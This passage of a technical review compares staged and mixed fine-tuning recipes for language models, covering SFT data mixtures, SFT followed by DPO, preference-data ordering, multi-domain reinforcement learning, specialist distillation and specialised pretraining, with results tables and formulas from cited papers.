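Conflict explains part of the mixed run's weakness. Some of the conversations were themselves about code or mathematics, with answers in a different style from those in the specialised datasets. When the team removed them, which left about 63,000 conversations, the mixed 7-billion-parameter model solved 17.7% of coding problems, the same as with DMT, and 49.1% of mathematics problems, well above DMT. Its chat score was 5.80, so DMT kept its lead there. (The coding test has only 164 problems, so the improvement from 14.6% to 17.7% is five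 problems.)

### A few hundred conversations among 130,000 other examples

The same paper includes a more direct test of scarcity. The team kept all 130,164 code and mathematics examples and reduced the number of conversations mixed in with them. The table compares the resulting chat scores with those of models trained on the same number of conversations alone. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

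| Conversations | Share of the mixture | Chat score, conversations alone | Chat score, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 0.3% | 4.00 | 4.69 |
| 1,344 | 1.0% | 5.11 | 5.16 |
| 5,378 | 4.0% | 5.61 | 5.27 |
| 21,515 | 14% | 5.85 | 5.73 |
| 86,060 | 40% | 5.88 | 5.76 |

The mixed models did better than the chat-only model with 336 conversations, about as well with 1,344, and fell furthest behind with 5,378. This suggests that dilution wasn't the main problem, since it should have put them furthest behind in the top rows.

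The result for 336 conversations is less impressive than it looks, because training on the coding instructions alone gave a chat score of 4.30, higher than training on the 336 conversations alone. The model evidently learned something about answering requests in general from the large coding dataset, and this accounts for part of its chat ability.

The team also held the number of conversations at 1,344 and varied the rest of the mixture from 508 examples to 130,164. As the conversations' share fell from 73% to 1%, the chat score stayed between 5.07 and 5.17. Dong and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters more than the ratio. This is the expected result for datasets that mostly don't conflict, since every run made three passes over its data and so used each conversation three times, whatever its share.

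Chat ability also takes unusually few examples to learn. The score rose from 4.00 to 5.11 between 336 and 1,344 conversations, then by only 0.77 more over the remaining 85,000 or so. The 33-billion-parameter model's score rose from 2.3 to 5.99 in the first step. Mathematics did not plateau in this way. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 22.7% with 1,720 examples to 49.1% with 110,142. A base model probably has most of what it needs for conversation, and a thousand examples are enough to bring it out.

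This is somewhat encouraging for a developer with a few thousand examples of general good behaviour. It may not apply to preferences that are harder to infer, or that the generic data contradicts. The small sets were also random samples of ordinary conversations. A test that averages over many kinds of question could miss a model's failure to learn a specific preference.

### A null result with phases of similar size

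Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, found no significant difference between training in phases and training on everything at once, which they call stacked training. Their main experiments used Granite 7B, an open model from IBM, and three phases:

| Phase | Content | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple instructions built from templates | 308,343 | 37% |
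| 2 | questions and answers based on textbooks | 231,178 | 28% |
| 3 | complex skills such as writing emails, logic and coding | 285,966 | 35% |

The stacked model scored 6.77 on the chat test that Dong and colleagues used, and the phased model scored 6.76. On school mathematics, the stacked model scored 39% and the phased model 37%. On a broad test of knowledge, they scored 53% and 52% respectively. The stacked model reached its best scores after processing about 4 million examples, counting repeats, while the phased model took about 8 million.

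Part of that difference comes from how the team ran the phases. They had to train long enough in each one to find the best version of the model before moving to the next. This makes phased training slower, but it should also have helped its final scores, so the lack of any advantage is fairly convincing. The learning rate was also constant after a short warm-up, so a decayed rate didn't put the last phase at a disadvantage.

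The team then split the data by difficulty, using answer length as a rough measure. In the phased run, the model trained on the shorter half, then on the longer half with 1% of the short examples as replay. Stacked training again scored slightly higher on chat, 6.67 to 6.61. With a similar split of a mathematics, reasoning and code dataset, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69% on school mathematics after stacked training and 67% after phased training. Pareja and colleagues used only one random seed, so differences this small could easily be noise.

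The main reasons to put a dataset last are that it is scarce or that it conflicts with the others. None of the three main datasets was scarce, and there is little sign that they conflicted. Most of the examples came from the same process, in which stronger models expanded a set of handwritten ones, and the phases covered different kinds of request. The experiment is good evidence against using phases by default, and against the idea that models benefit from seeing easy instructions before hard ones. It is much weaker evidence about whether to use phases when there are 5,000 careful examples and a million generic ones.

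### Conflict between datasets of equal size

Mixing can also do harm when no dataset is small. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,000 hard problems and long worked solutions, then used a language model to reverse each problem. One original problem asks for positive integers that satisfy $a^3 + b^4 + c^5 = d^{11}$ with $abc < 10^5$. The reversed version gives two solutions, (128, 32, 16, 4) and (160, 16, 8, 4), and asks for the equation and the constraint.

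The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on each set separately and on both together. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics and science tests, none of which consists of reversed problems.

| Training data | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | 25.9% | 42.6% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 reversed | 27.5% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| 500 of each | 24.5% | 40.3% | not tested |
| 1,000 of each | 23.1% | 31.5% | 53.6% |

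At 7 billion parameters, the full mixture did much worse than either half. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 77% with the original examples to 56% with the mixture, a drop too large to be just bad luck on a small test. Each set made up exactly half of the data, so neither was diluted the way a small preference set would be, and upweighting one of them would not have been an obvious remedy.

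Deng and colleagues suggest that training on both directions of reasoning gives the model competing goals. To check this, they compared the probability a model gives to the right solution with the probability it gives to the solution of the opposite problem. Models trained on one direction kept a clear gap between the two probabilities, but the gap nearly closed in the model trained on both.

This explanation is plausible but not established. The questions show which direction is wanted, so a model could in principle learn both, and the 14-billion-parameter model did better with the mixture than with the original examples alone. The length of training may also be part of the cause. Every run lasted ten epochs, so the full mixture took twice as many steps as either half. With 500 examples of each kind, and so the same number of steps as either half, the 7-billion-parameter model lost only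 2.3 points compared with the original examples alone.

The team didn't try the obvious alternative of training on one direction and then the other. They did add a DPO stage that trained the model to prefer the solution that matched the question. This raised the mixed 7-billion-parameter model from 31.5% to 38.6%, which recovered part of the loss from mixing, but the models trained on only one direction, with half of the data, still scored higher.

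### Short and long answers at seven ratios

Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, varied the training schedule and the ratio of long to short examples together. They wanted a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason at length about hard problems and answer easy ones briefly, and used the conversation format to signal which to do. They always used 1,500 examples of long reasoning and varied the number of short answers from 375 to 6,000.

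The schedule made very little difference. Averaged over the seven ratios, accuracy on hard problems was 20.8% when the examples were interleaved, 20.8% when long reasoning came last and 20.2% when it came first. On easy problems, the scores were 69.5%, 69.2% and 68.7%, in the same order. The best schedule changed from one ratio to the next, but much of that variation is probably noise because each test had 375 questions.

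The ratio had a larger effect. With the same number of long examples, accuracy on hard problems averaged 22.4% when long reasoning made up 80% of the data and 19.9% when it made up 20%. The short answers seem to have interfered here, whereas Dong and colleagues found that chat scores stayed flat. The gap was similar when long reasoning came last (22.7% and 20.0%) and when the two kinds were interleaved (22.5% and 20.8%).

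That comparison may understate how well staging works. The paper describes a single stream of examples and a cosine learning rate schedule. If one schedule covered the whole stream, the long reasoning examples were trained at an average of about 3% of the peak learning rate when placed in the last fifth of the run, compared with about 50% when interleaved. A separate stage with its own warm-up might have done better.

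Two other papers from 2026 favour mixing. One of them, *MedGuideX*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on factual medical questions and on counterfactual versions of them. It reports better results on two medical tests from an equal mixture of the two question types than from training on one type after the other, in either order.

*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared mixed and sequential SFT on two kinds of data, one with written-out reasoning and one without. The model trained in sequence saw the reasoning data last, in a format that matches the tests, and often scored higher immediately after SFT. The mixed model started reinforcement learning with the lowest scores, but after the same reinforcement learning stage it was ahead on all three tests, apparently because the last SFT stage had overwritten part of what the sequential model learned earlier. A developer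 who tests a model straight after the last stage of a staged schedule, and then keeps training it, can therefore overestimate the schedule's benefit.

### Two-stage recipes in 2026

Developers still disagree about whether to split instruction tuning into phases. *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes three stages of SFT, from a large general dataset to a small, pruned one for targeted improvement. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) rejects this kind of curriculum in favour of one run with weighted sources, in which code and agent data make up about 30% of the mixture.

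Among those who do use two stages, most keep some of the earlier data, but the amounts vary enormously. Jinnai (2026), in *CAT-Translate*, trained small models to translate between Japanese and English. The first stage used varied text, mostly single sentences, and progress largely stopped after about 100,000 steps. The models still struggled with patents and scientific abstracts, so the second stage concentrated on difficult, longer passages, with many of the translations coming from a larger model than before. It also kept 10% of the first stage's examples to preserve variety. (That is 10% of the first dataset, which could be a much larger or smaller share of the second stage.)

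Jinnai doesn't claim that this recipe is the best one, and had too little computing power to test many alternatives. Since the first stage had stopped improving, changing the data was a sensible next step. It's unclear whether the harder passages would have worked as well if they had been mixed in from the start.

*MinerU2.5-Pro* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much closer to the one in this argument, with scarce expert labels and plentiful automatic ones. Its 1.2-billion-parameter model converts images of document pages into structured text. The first stage used 65.5 million examples with automatic labels. For the second, experts corrected the labels of 192,000 examples (0.3% of all the data) on which existing models disagreed.

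The second stage wasn't devoted to the expert examples, however. It contained 3.9 million examples in total, so about 95% of it was replay. The balance depended on the task:

| Task | Expert examples to replay | Expert share |
|---|---|---|
| Page layout | 6 : 1 | 86% |
| Image analysis | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Tables | 1 : 10 | 9% |
| Formulas | 1 : 25 | 4% |
| Plain text | 1 : 50 | 2% |

Text recognition had few hard examples, so the team used more replay there to preserve the model's existing abilities. For most tasks, the second stage is therefore closer to a mixture with upweighting than to a final stage on the small set alone. Overall, the second stage raised the expert examples' share by a factor of about 17.

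The model's overall score on a document benchmark rose from 94.29 to 95.25 in this stage. Tables improved most, from 90.37 to 92.87, while formulas barely changed (96.40 to 96.48). Tables may have gained more because they had a larger expert share or because they had more room to improve. Although the stage was built around hard examples, the gain was larger on ordinary pages (1.06 points) than on the hardest ones (0.74).

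The expert labels may not account for all of the second stage's 0.96-point gain, because they weren't the only change. The peak learning rate for the language part of the model was 20 times lower than in the first stage, and the model trained on nearly 4 million more examples. Wang and colleagues report the gain from each stage but no run with all the data mixed together. As with Cohere's reward model, a second stage with the same settings but only automatic labels would show how much of the gain came from the expert labels.

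## Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation

Developers can do instruction tuning in one run or several, but they nearly always run preference training as a separate stage after SFT. The two stages use different losses. Since staging is already the norm here, the question is what drawbacks training in sequence has.

### Why the second stage can undo the first

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, study how far a model ends up from the best trade-off between the SFT and DPO losses when it is trained on one and then the other. They measure the gap between the model's combined loss, $\lambda L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{SFT}}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the lowest value any model could reach. They prove that, for some pairs of datasets, this gap stays above a fixed amount for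 every such $\lambda$, however long the two stages last.

The proof is for a simplified model in which each answer has a fixed list of features $\phi$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi}$. Both losses are then convex. (For DPO, the normalising constants cancel, so the margin between two answers depends only on $\theta \cdot (\phi^+ - \phi^-)$.) The result therefore resembles the one-parameter example, in which running the second stage to convergence removes all effect of the first.

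In the theorem, DPO comes first and SFT second, the reverse of the usual order. This happens in practice when someone fine-tunes a finished chat model on their own data. Both stages in the theorem also run for the same large number of steps, whereas a small preference set might supply only a few dozen, so a short preference stage after SFT could do much less damage.

When DPO follows SFT, as is usual, it penalises drift from the SFT model. Fernando and colleagues argue that this penalty can't prevent the model from forgetting what it learned in SFT, because it applies only to prompts from the preference set, which may be quite different from the SFT prompts.

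### Alternating between the two losses

An obvious remedy is to minimise the combined loss at every step. In standard software, this means holding the intermediate results of two calculations in memory at once. With the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, this joint training took over 50% longer than sequential training and raised GPU use by more than 35%. A developer could save memory by computing the two gradients one after the other and adding them, but each step would still process both kinds of example.

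The team's first algorithm, ALRIGHT, uses only one loss per step:

1. Choose DPO with probability $\lambda$, and SFT otherwise.
2. Draw data of the chosen kind and take one gradient step on its loss.
3. Repeat until the end of the run.

On average, these steps follow the gradient of the combined loss, so ALRIGHT is ordinary mixed training with $\lambda$ as the mixing ratio, except that each batch holds only one kind of data. For the simplified model, Fernando and colleagues prove that the gap is at most a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million cuts this bound by a factor of about 7.

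The other algorithm, MAXRIGHT, chooses the loss that is further from its best value:

1. Before the main run, train on each loss alone to estimate the lowest values, $L^*_{\text{DPO}}$ and $L^*_{\text{SFT}}$.
2. At each step, draw data of both kinds and compute $\lambda(L_{\text{DPO}} - L^*_{\text{DPO}})$ and $(1-\lambda)(L_{\text{SFT}} - L^*_{\text{SFT}})$.
3. Take one gradient step on the loss with the larger result.

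Suppose the DPO loss is 0.2 above its best value and the SFT loss is 0.3 above its own. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weighted gaps are 0.10 for DPO and 0.15 for SFT, so the next update is an SFT step. With $\lambda = 0.75$, they are 0.15 and 0.075, so the next update is a DPO step.

Evaluating both losses at every step is slow, so a faster version evaluates them only every $k$ steps and uses older values in between. With $k = 1{,}000$, the model oscillated between the two objectives.

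On Pythia-1B, MAXRIGHT came closest to the lowest values of both losses at every $\lambda$ tested. Training with DPO and then SFT left the model biased towards SFT, even when the DPO stage was five times as long.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The preference pairs came from a public dataset on helpful and harmless answers, and the SFT data was instructions with answers by GPT-4. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to one from the preference dataset's test data. The sequential runs split training between SFT and DPO in the ratios 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3, to match the three values of $\lambda$.

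| Method | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Combined loss | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

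The differences on MMLU were small, and the new algorithms scored below sequential training in two of six comparisons. They gained 20 to 31 points in win rate over sequential training, but the plain combined loss gained 19 to 29. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on both losses together, and the algorithms mainly reduce the computation this requires.

The win rate is also an imperfect measure of preference learning. A model can raise its win rate by imitating the GPT-4 answers in the SFT data, because the judge is a model closely related to GPT-4. ALRIGHT's win rate was about the same whether a quarter or three quarters of its steps used DPO, so the amount of preference training can't have affected it much.

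Both datasets were large and public, so these results don't show that joint training suits a scarce preference set. With a million SFT examples and 5,000 preference pairs, alternating at $\lambda = 0.5$ would use each pair about 200 times. The model would probably memorise the pairs, as reward models do after far fewer passes. A smaller $\lambda$ would avoid this but also give the preferences less weight.

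### A little SFT before the preference pairs

Doing SFT first also has a benefit that joint training could lose. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) examines how to divide a fixed data budget between SFT examples and preference pairs, across four tasks, several model sizes and a range of annotation costs.

With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using them all for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to combine SFT with preference optimisation, often with a growing share for preference pairs. Running DPO directly on the base model gave poor results on tasks such as mathematics. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first improved performance by 15–20% on tests like GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

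A base model doesn't reliably write out its reasoning step by step, so DPO has to move it a long way from its usual answers. Raghavendra and colleagues call this a cold-start problem. DPO is probably poorly suited to such a large change, because it can widen the margin between two unlikely answers without teaching the model to write the preferred one.

Here a small dataset has a large effect because it comes first. If every example cost the same, a developer who could afford 5,000 would need fewer than 500 of them for SFT. This doesn't mean that careful data should generally come first, since a model that has already been through SFT on a million generic examples has no cold start to overcome. A developer who can pay for only a few hundred examples should probably ask people to write good answers rather than compare pairs.

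### Varied preference data first, better data later

Preference training may also benefit from stages. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two sources of answers for DPO in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. The static pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many models, while the on-policy pairs were answers the model being trained had just written. A separate model, PairRM, labelled both kinds, so the labels followed the same standard.

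The team trained three models for two rounds each, using one kind of pair per round. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to reference answers, after a correction for length.

| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Static | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Static, then static | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
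| Static, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then static | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained 9.5 points from on-policy pairs, which are built from the model's own answers, and 3.1 from static pairs, whereas Zephyr gained 5.6 from on-policy pairs and 12.7 from static ones. After one round on static pairs, Zephyr gained far more from on-policy pairs than from static ones, as Llama 3 had.

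Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. In "preference injection", the model needs diverse answers to learn what people like in general. In "preference fine-tuning", it needs high-quality answers to refine what it has learned. Llama 3 Instruct had reached the later stage before the experiment began, which makes sense because Meta had already trained it on preferences. Zephyr had only been through SFT. The team also proposes determining a model's stage by checking whether the static answers or the model's own are closer to what the preference labels favour.

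For Zephyr, training on static pairs and then on-policy ones beat the reverse order by about 11 points. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two runs also used different data. In the better run, the model wrote its own answers after a round of training, so those answers were probably better than the ones in the other run. Phi-2 gained little from any schedule.

The results are consistent with training on plentiful, varied pairs before a smaller set of better ones. They don't test whether mixing the two would dilute the better set, because no run combined them in one round. PairRM supplied all the labels, so the runs also didn't use scarce human judgement. Late in training, Llama 3 and Zephyr gained little from pairs containing old answers from other models, so a developer whose carefully made pairs contain such answers should be particularly cautious about saving them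 for last.

### Whether the effects of a last stage survive

If further training quickly erases the effects of the final stage, staging is a poor choice for a model that will be updated later.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training erases what a model learned from a small dataset faster than what it learned from a large one. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. In their analysis, if the large dataset is $k$ times the size of the small one, training on a little new data worsens the model's fit to the small dataset roughly $k$ times as fast. For 995,000 generic examples and 5,000 preference examples, $k$ is 199. For pretraining data and alignment data, it can be many thousands.

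But the theorem describes one model fitted to all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for training order. It also assumes a particular distribution of frequencies within each dataset. It supports the general idea that small datasets influence a model only weakly, but it doesn't show that what a model learns from a dataset is more fragile because that dataset came last.

The experiments are harder to reconcile with the claim that the effects of small datasets fade faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. Ji and colleagues attribute the faster fall to how far these models had moved from their pretrained state. Scores also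 fell faster at first for larger models and models with more pretraining.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation based on variety. Let $q$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. Let $a^+_v$ and $a^-_v$ be the probabilities of token $v$ within its aligned and unaligned answers, and $p_v$ the frequency of that token in the new training data. In the simplest version of their theory, one SFT step changes $q$ in proportion to

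$$q(1-q)\Big[\underbrace{-q\sum_v (a^+_v)^2 + (1-q)\sum_v (a^-_v)^2}_{\text{rebound}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_v (a^+_v - a^-_v)\,p_v}_{\text{driving force}}\Big]$$

The driving force depends on the new data, and the rebound depends only on the model. Suppose 90% of answers are safe, and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. If every safe answer opens with the same token, the rebound is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If the safe answers are spread evenly over four opening tokens, it is about $-0.22$. New data unrelated to safety gives a driving force near zero, so the rebound dominates and safety falls, about four times as fast in the model with one safe opening as in the model with four.

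To test this, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safety data at four levels of variety, from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. The more varied sets produced safer models, and their safety wore off more slowly under later training, even on ordinary harmless instructions. Training longer on the safe data didn't help much. In a related test, models quickly returned to their starting level no matter how long the safety stage had lasted.

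Models that had become broadly misaligned recovered after a few steps of training on harmless data, but relapsed quickly when the bad data returned. More generally, a model that had lost a behaviour relearned it faster if it had originally trained on it for longer, even when the models being compared started with similar scores. So a final training stage can still affect how a model learns after its visible effect has gone.

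These experiments used only SFT, and the team measured the models' behaviour, not the two forces directly. Whether the effects of DPO last longer is an open question. For a developer with a small preference set, both papers suggest that more passes over the same examples won't make the result durable, but a more varied set might. The developer can also keep the set and rerun the last stage after each update, which should get quicker, or introduce some of the data during pretraining.

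### One domain after another, or all at once

Many developers now follow SFT with reinforcement learning in several domains, such as mathematics, code and human preferences. They disagree about whether to train on these domains in stages or as a mixture.

At NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained on one domain at a time in *Nemotron-Cascade*, starting with human preferences and continuing with strict instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They did this partly because a mixed batch has to wait for its slowest examples. A simple rule can check a mathematics answer almost at once, but a program has to be run to see whether it works. Separate stages also allow different settings for each domain.

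The team gives four reasons why this sequence causes little forgetting:

- In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just written, so useful old behaviour keeps appearing in the training data, unlike in SFT.
- The reward depends on whether the answer is good, so the model doesn't have to match a new set of exact wordings.
- Most of the rewards agree with one another. For instance, less rambling helps in every domain.
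- The team removed overlapping prompts and moved from general domains to specialised ones.

Results for the final 8-billion-parameter model suggest that gains from early preference training can last through later stages. Its score on ArenaHard, a test of answers to open-ended requests, rose from 70.0 after SFT to 87.9 at the end of training. Four other stages followed the preference stage, and some of the gain may come from them. However, the domains interfere when their prompts overlap. Leaving mathematics prompts in the preference stage lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 2%.

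Training on the model's own answers may not be enough by itself to prevent forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which trained robot-control models on tasks in sequence with reinforcement learning, also found little forgetting. But the forgetting came back when the study replaced the large pretrained model or updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA.

NVIDIA changed the order of its training stages for its next model. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the best order depends on the model and its data. Training on strict instructions, such as a word limit, lowered human preference scores, while preference training hardly affected instruction following. The team therefore moved strict instructions to the start and preference training to a later stage, where it could repair the damage. This is a sensible general rule for ordering stages, but it does not take dataset size into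 account.

The new recipe also mixes domains where they don't conflict. One stage combines science questions (55%), the use of software tools (30%) and structured output (15%), after tests showed no loss from blending them. Training on long documents got its own stage because adding other domains lowered unrelated scores. Competitive programming also got its own stage, with only 3,500 hard prompts. This is close to the small, careful final set recommended in the argument for staging, although it wasn't the last stage, because software engineering came after it.

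For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain and used the specialists' answers as training data for the main model. It then combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning instead of training on them in separate stages. The company said this balances performance across the domains and avoids the forgetting that comes with several stages, but it published no comparison with a staged version.

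### Specialists combined into one model

DeepSeek dropped that mixed stage from its next model. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it again trained specialists, but combined more than ten of them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from teachers' judgements of its own answers. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that domain gives its own probability for each token. In a common version of the method, which NVIDIA uses, the feedback for a token is

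$$\log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the feedback is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the feedback is −1.10. DeepSeek instead compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, which takes more computation but makes training steadier. It presents the method as a way to avoid the performance losses that mixed reinforcement learning often causes, again without a direct comparison.

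*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) argues that joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile competing updates, while sequential training makes the result depend on the training order. The model's developers instead distilled four specialists into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach with seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) with twelve.

Other recipes use distillation to counter the loss of skills across training stages. *GLM-5* (2026) runs its reinforcement-learning stages one after another, reports that earlier skills could degrade, and adds a final stage in which saved copies from earlier stages act as teachers. NVIDIA's newer recipe includes a similar stage midway through, because scores still drifted as the number of stages grew. Its three teachers are the original SFT model, a copy trained on human preferences, and a copy from the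 stages on instructions and mixed domains.

In NVIDIA's tests, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on hard ArenaHard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of ordinary preference training raised it to 80.7. Both methods scored about 71 on creative writing. The comparison overstates distillation's advantage, since the preference teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning.

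Distillation doesn't remove the problem of combining sources. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) rescales each domain's feedback so that domains with widely varying feedback don't have too much influence on the student. This imbalance is similar to the uneven gradients that Wu and colleagues found in reinforcement learning. Results also depend heavily on the details of the distillation recipe. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a student kept 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

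Order matters again when the student learns from its teachers one at a time. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a stage of training on code lowered the student's score on one set of logic tasks from 43.2 to 30.6. Replaying the old domains, with the previous version of the student as the teacher, raised the average score.

This approach could help a developer with a small preference set, though none of these reports discusses that use. The developer could train one copy of the model on the 5,000 preference examples alone, then use it as a teacher. The final mixture would need only prompts for the teacher to judge, and prompts are easy to get, so the preference share could be large without repeating any human label. But the student would also learn the teacher's mistakes, including any quirks of the 5,000 examples that the teacher had overfitted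 to.

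## Introducing scarce data before the last stage

A developer who controls pretraining can also guard against overfitting by introducing the small set long before the last stage. This is the strongest alternative to saving the set for the end, and Kotha and Liang's gains from moving target data earlier suggest it can work. The clearest evidence comes from technical subjects such as music notation and mathematical proofs. Results are more mixed for data about values.

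### The fine-tuning set repeated throughout pretraining

*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, by researchers at the data company DatologyAI, describes specialised pretraining, which mixes the domain data used for fine-tuning into pretraining. The researchers used three domain sets of about 300 million tokens each, covering symbolic music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. For each model, one domain set made up between 0.1% and 5% of those tokens, and general web text made up the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on the same domain set in the usual way. At a 5% share, pretraining covered the domain set about 33 times.

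The team pretrained the baseline models only on general text. They fine-tuned every model until further passes stopped lowering its loss on new domain examples, and they tuned the learning rate, so too little domain training doesn't explain the baseline's higher loss.

| Domain | Reduction in domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap between 1B and 3B models closed |
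|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

On music, specialised pretraining needed about 114 billion tokens to match the baseline's performance at 200 billion. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model did better than a 3-billion-parameter baseline. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points on a mathematics test and up to 4 on a music theory test, even though the reductions in loss look small.

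The gain depends on how unfamiliar the domain is. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, the benefit of adding translated sentence pairs early rose from about 2% to 5% as the team cut the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining from 10% to 0.1%. Preference examples are mostly ordinary prose, so early exposure may help less with them than it did with music notation.

### Dilution as protection against overfitting

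Giving scarce data a small share of each batch is useful here, although the argument for staging is that a small share is a weakness. When the models trained on domain data alone, their loss on new examples began to rise after roughly five passes. When that data was mixed into pretraining, they could make dozens of passes before this happened.

The researchers think the general text discourages memorisation. An update that only helps the model recall one piece of music may slightly worsen its predictions elsewhere, and the general examples then push the parameters back. An update that captures a pattern common to all the music lasts because every other music example reinforces it. In the one-parameter example, the same pull from generic data kept the mixed run close to $A$. The pull does harm when it removes a preference rather than a memorised quirk.

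Early exposure also shortens the last stage, because a model that already predicts the domain fairly well needs fewer fine-tuning steps. Training can then stop before the model overfits, and the model forgets less general knowledge. Even the model that had made 33 passes over the music in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than the baseline, which was seeing the music for the first time. Replaying general text by adding 10% of it to fine-tuning helped the baseline, but specialised pretraining without any replay did much better.

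Even diluted repetition eventually does harm. The team modelled the loss on new domain examples after $T$ tokens of pretraining as

$$L_{\text{test}} = \underbrace{A\,T^{-a} + C}_{\text{training loss}} + \underbrace{G\,T^{\,g}}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

where the other letters are constants for a given domain share, and $a$ and $g$ are positive. The training loss falls as $T$ grows, while the gap between training examples and new ones widens. Setting the derivative to zero gives the length of training at which the total is lowest:

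$$T^* = \left(\frac{aA}{gG}\right)^{1/(a+g)}$$

A larger domain share speeds up overfitting, so this point arrives sooner. On music, a 10% share was best for runs shorter than about 30 billion tokens, 5% for runs between about 30 and 240 billion, and 2% for longer runs. When fitted only to runs with shares of up to 5%, the formula correctly predicted that a run with a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

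### Sets too small to repeat throughout pretraining

Specialised pretraining works less well when the domain set is very small. The team repeated the music experiment with 30 million tokens and with 3 million. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, the method still helped at every dataset size. After 120 billion or more, it helped less with the smaller sets and sometimes hurt performance.

For the 30-million-token music set, introducing the data late worked better than specialised pretraining from the start. The team took a baseline model after 180 billion tokens and trained it on 20 billion more, of which 1% was music. That is 200 million music tokens, or nearly seven passes over the set, the same number that a 0.1% share of all 200 billion tokens would give. The number of passes therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a higher concentration near the end seems to have helped. With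 3 million tokens, the same schedule makes about 67 passes, and the model overfitted badly.

A preference set is likely to be smaller still. If 5,000 examples average 300 tokens each, the set has 1.5 million tokens, and even a 0.1% share of 200 billion would repeat it 133 times. Five passes would make up about 0.004% of the 200 billion. At that share the model might learn very little, as with the biographies, though general habits should be easier to learn. Putting the five passes into the last 20 billion tokens would raise the share to about 0.04%. For a set of this size, these results favour adding the data at the end of pretraining rather than the beginning, with the usual fine-tuning still to follow.

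### Skills that last through later fine-tuning

Early exposure can also have a benefit that appears only after later fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models on general web text, then on a smaller target set, then on different material that could make them forget the target. Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The target set was either music notation or instructions with answers, and the last stage used 200 million tokens of chemistry, music or instructions.

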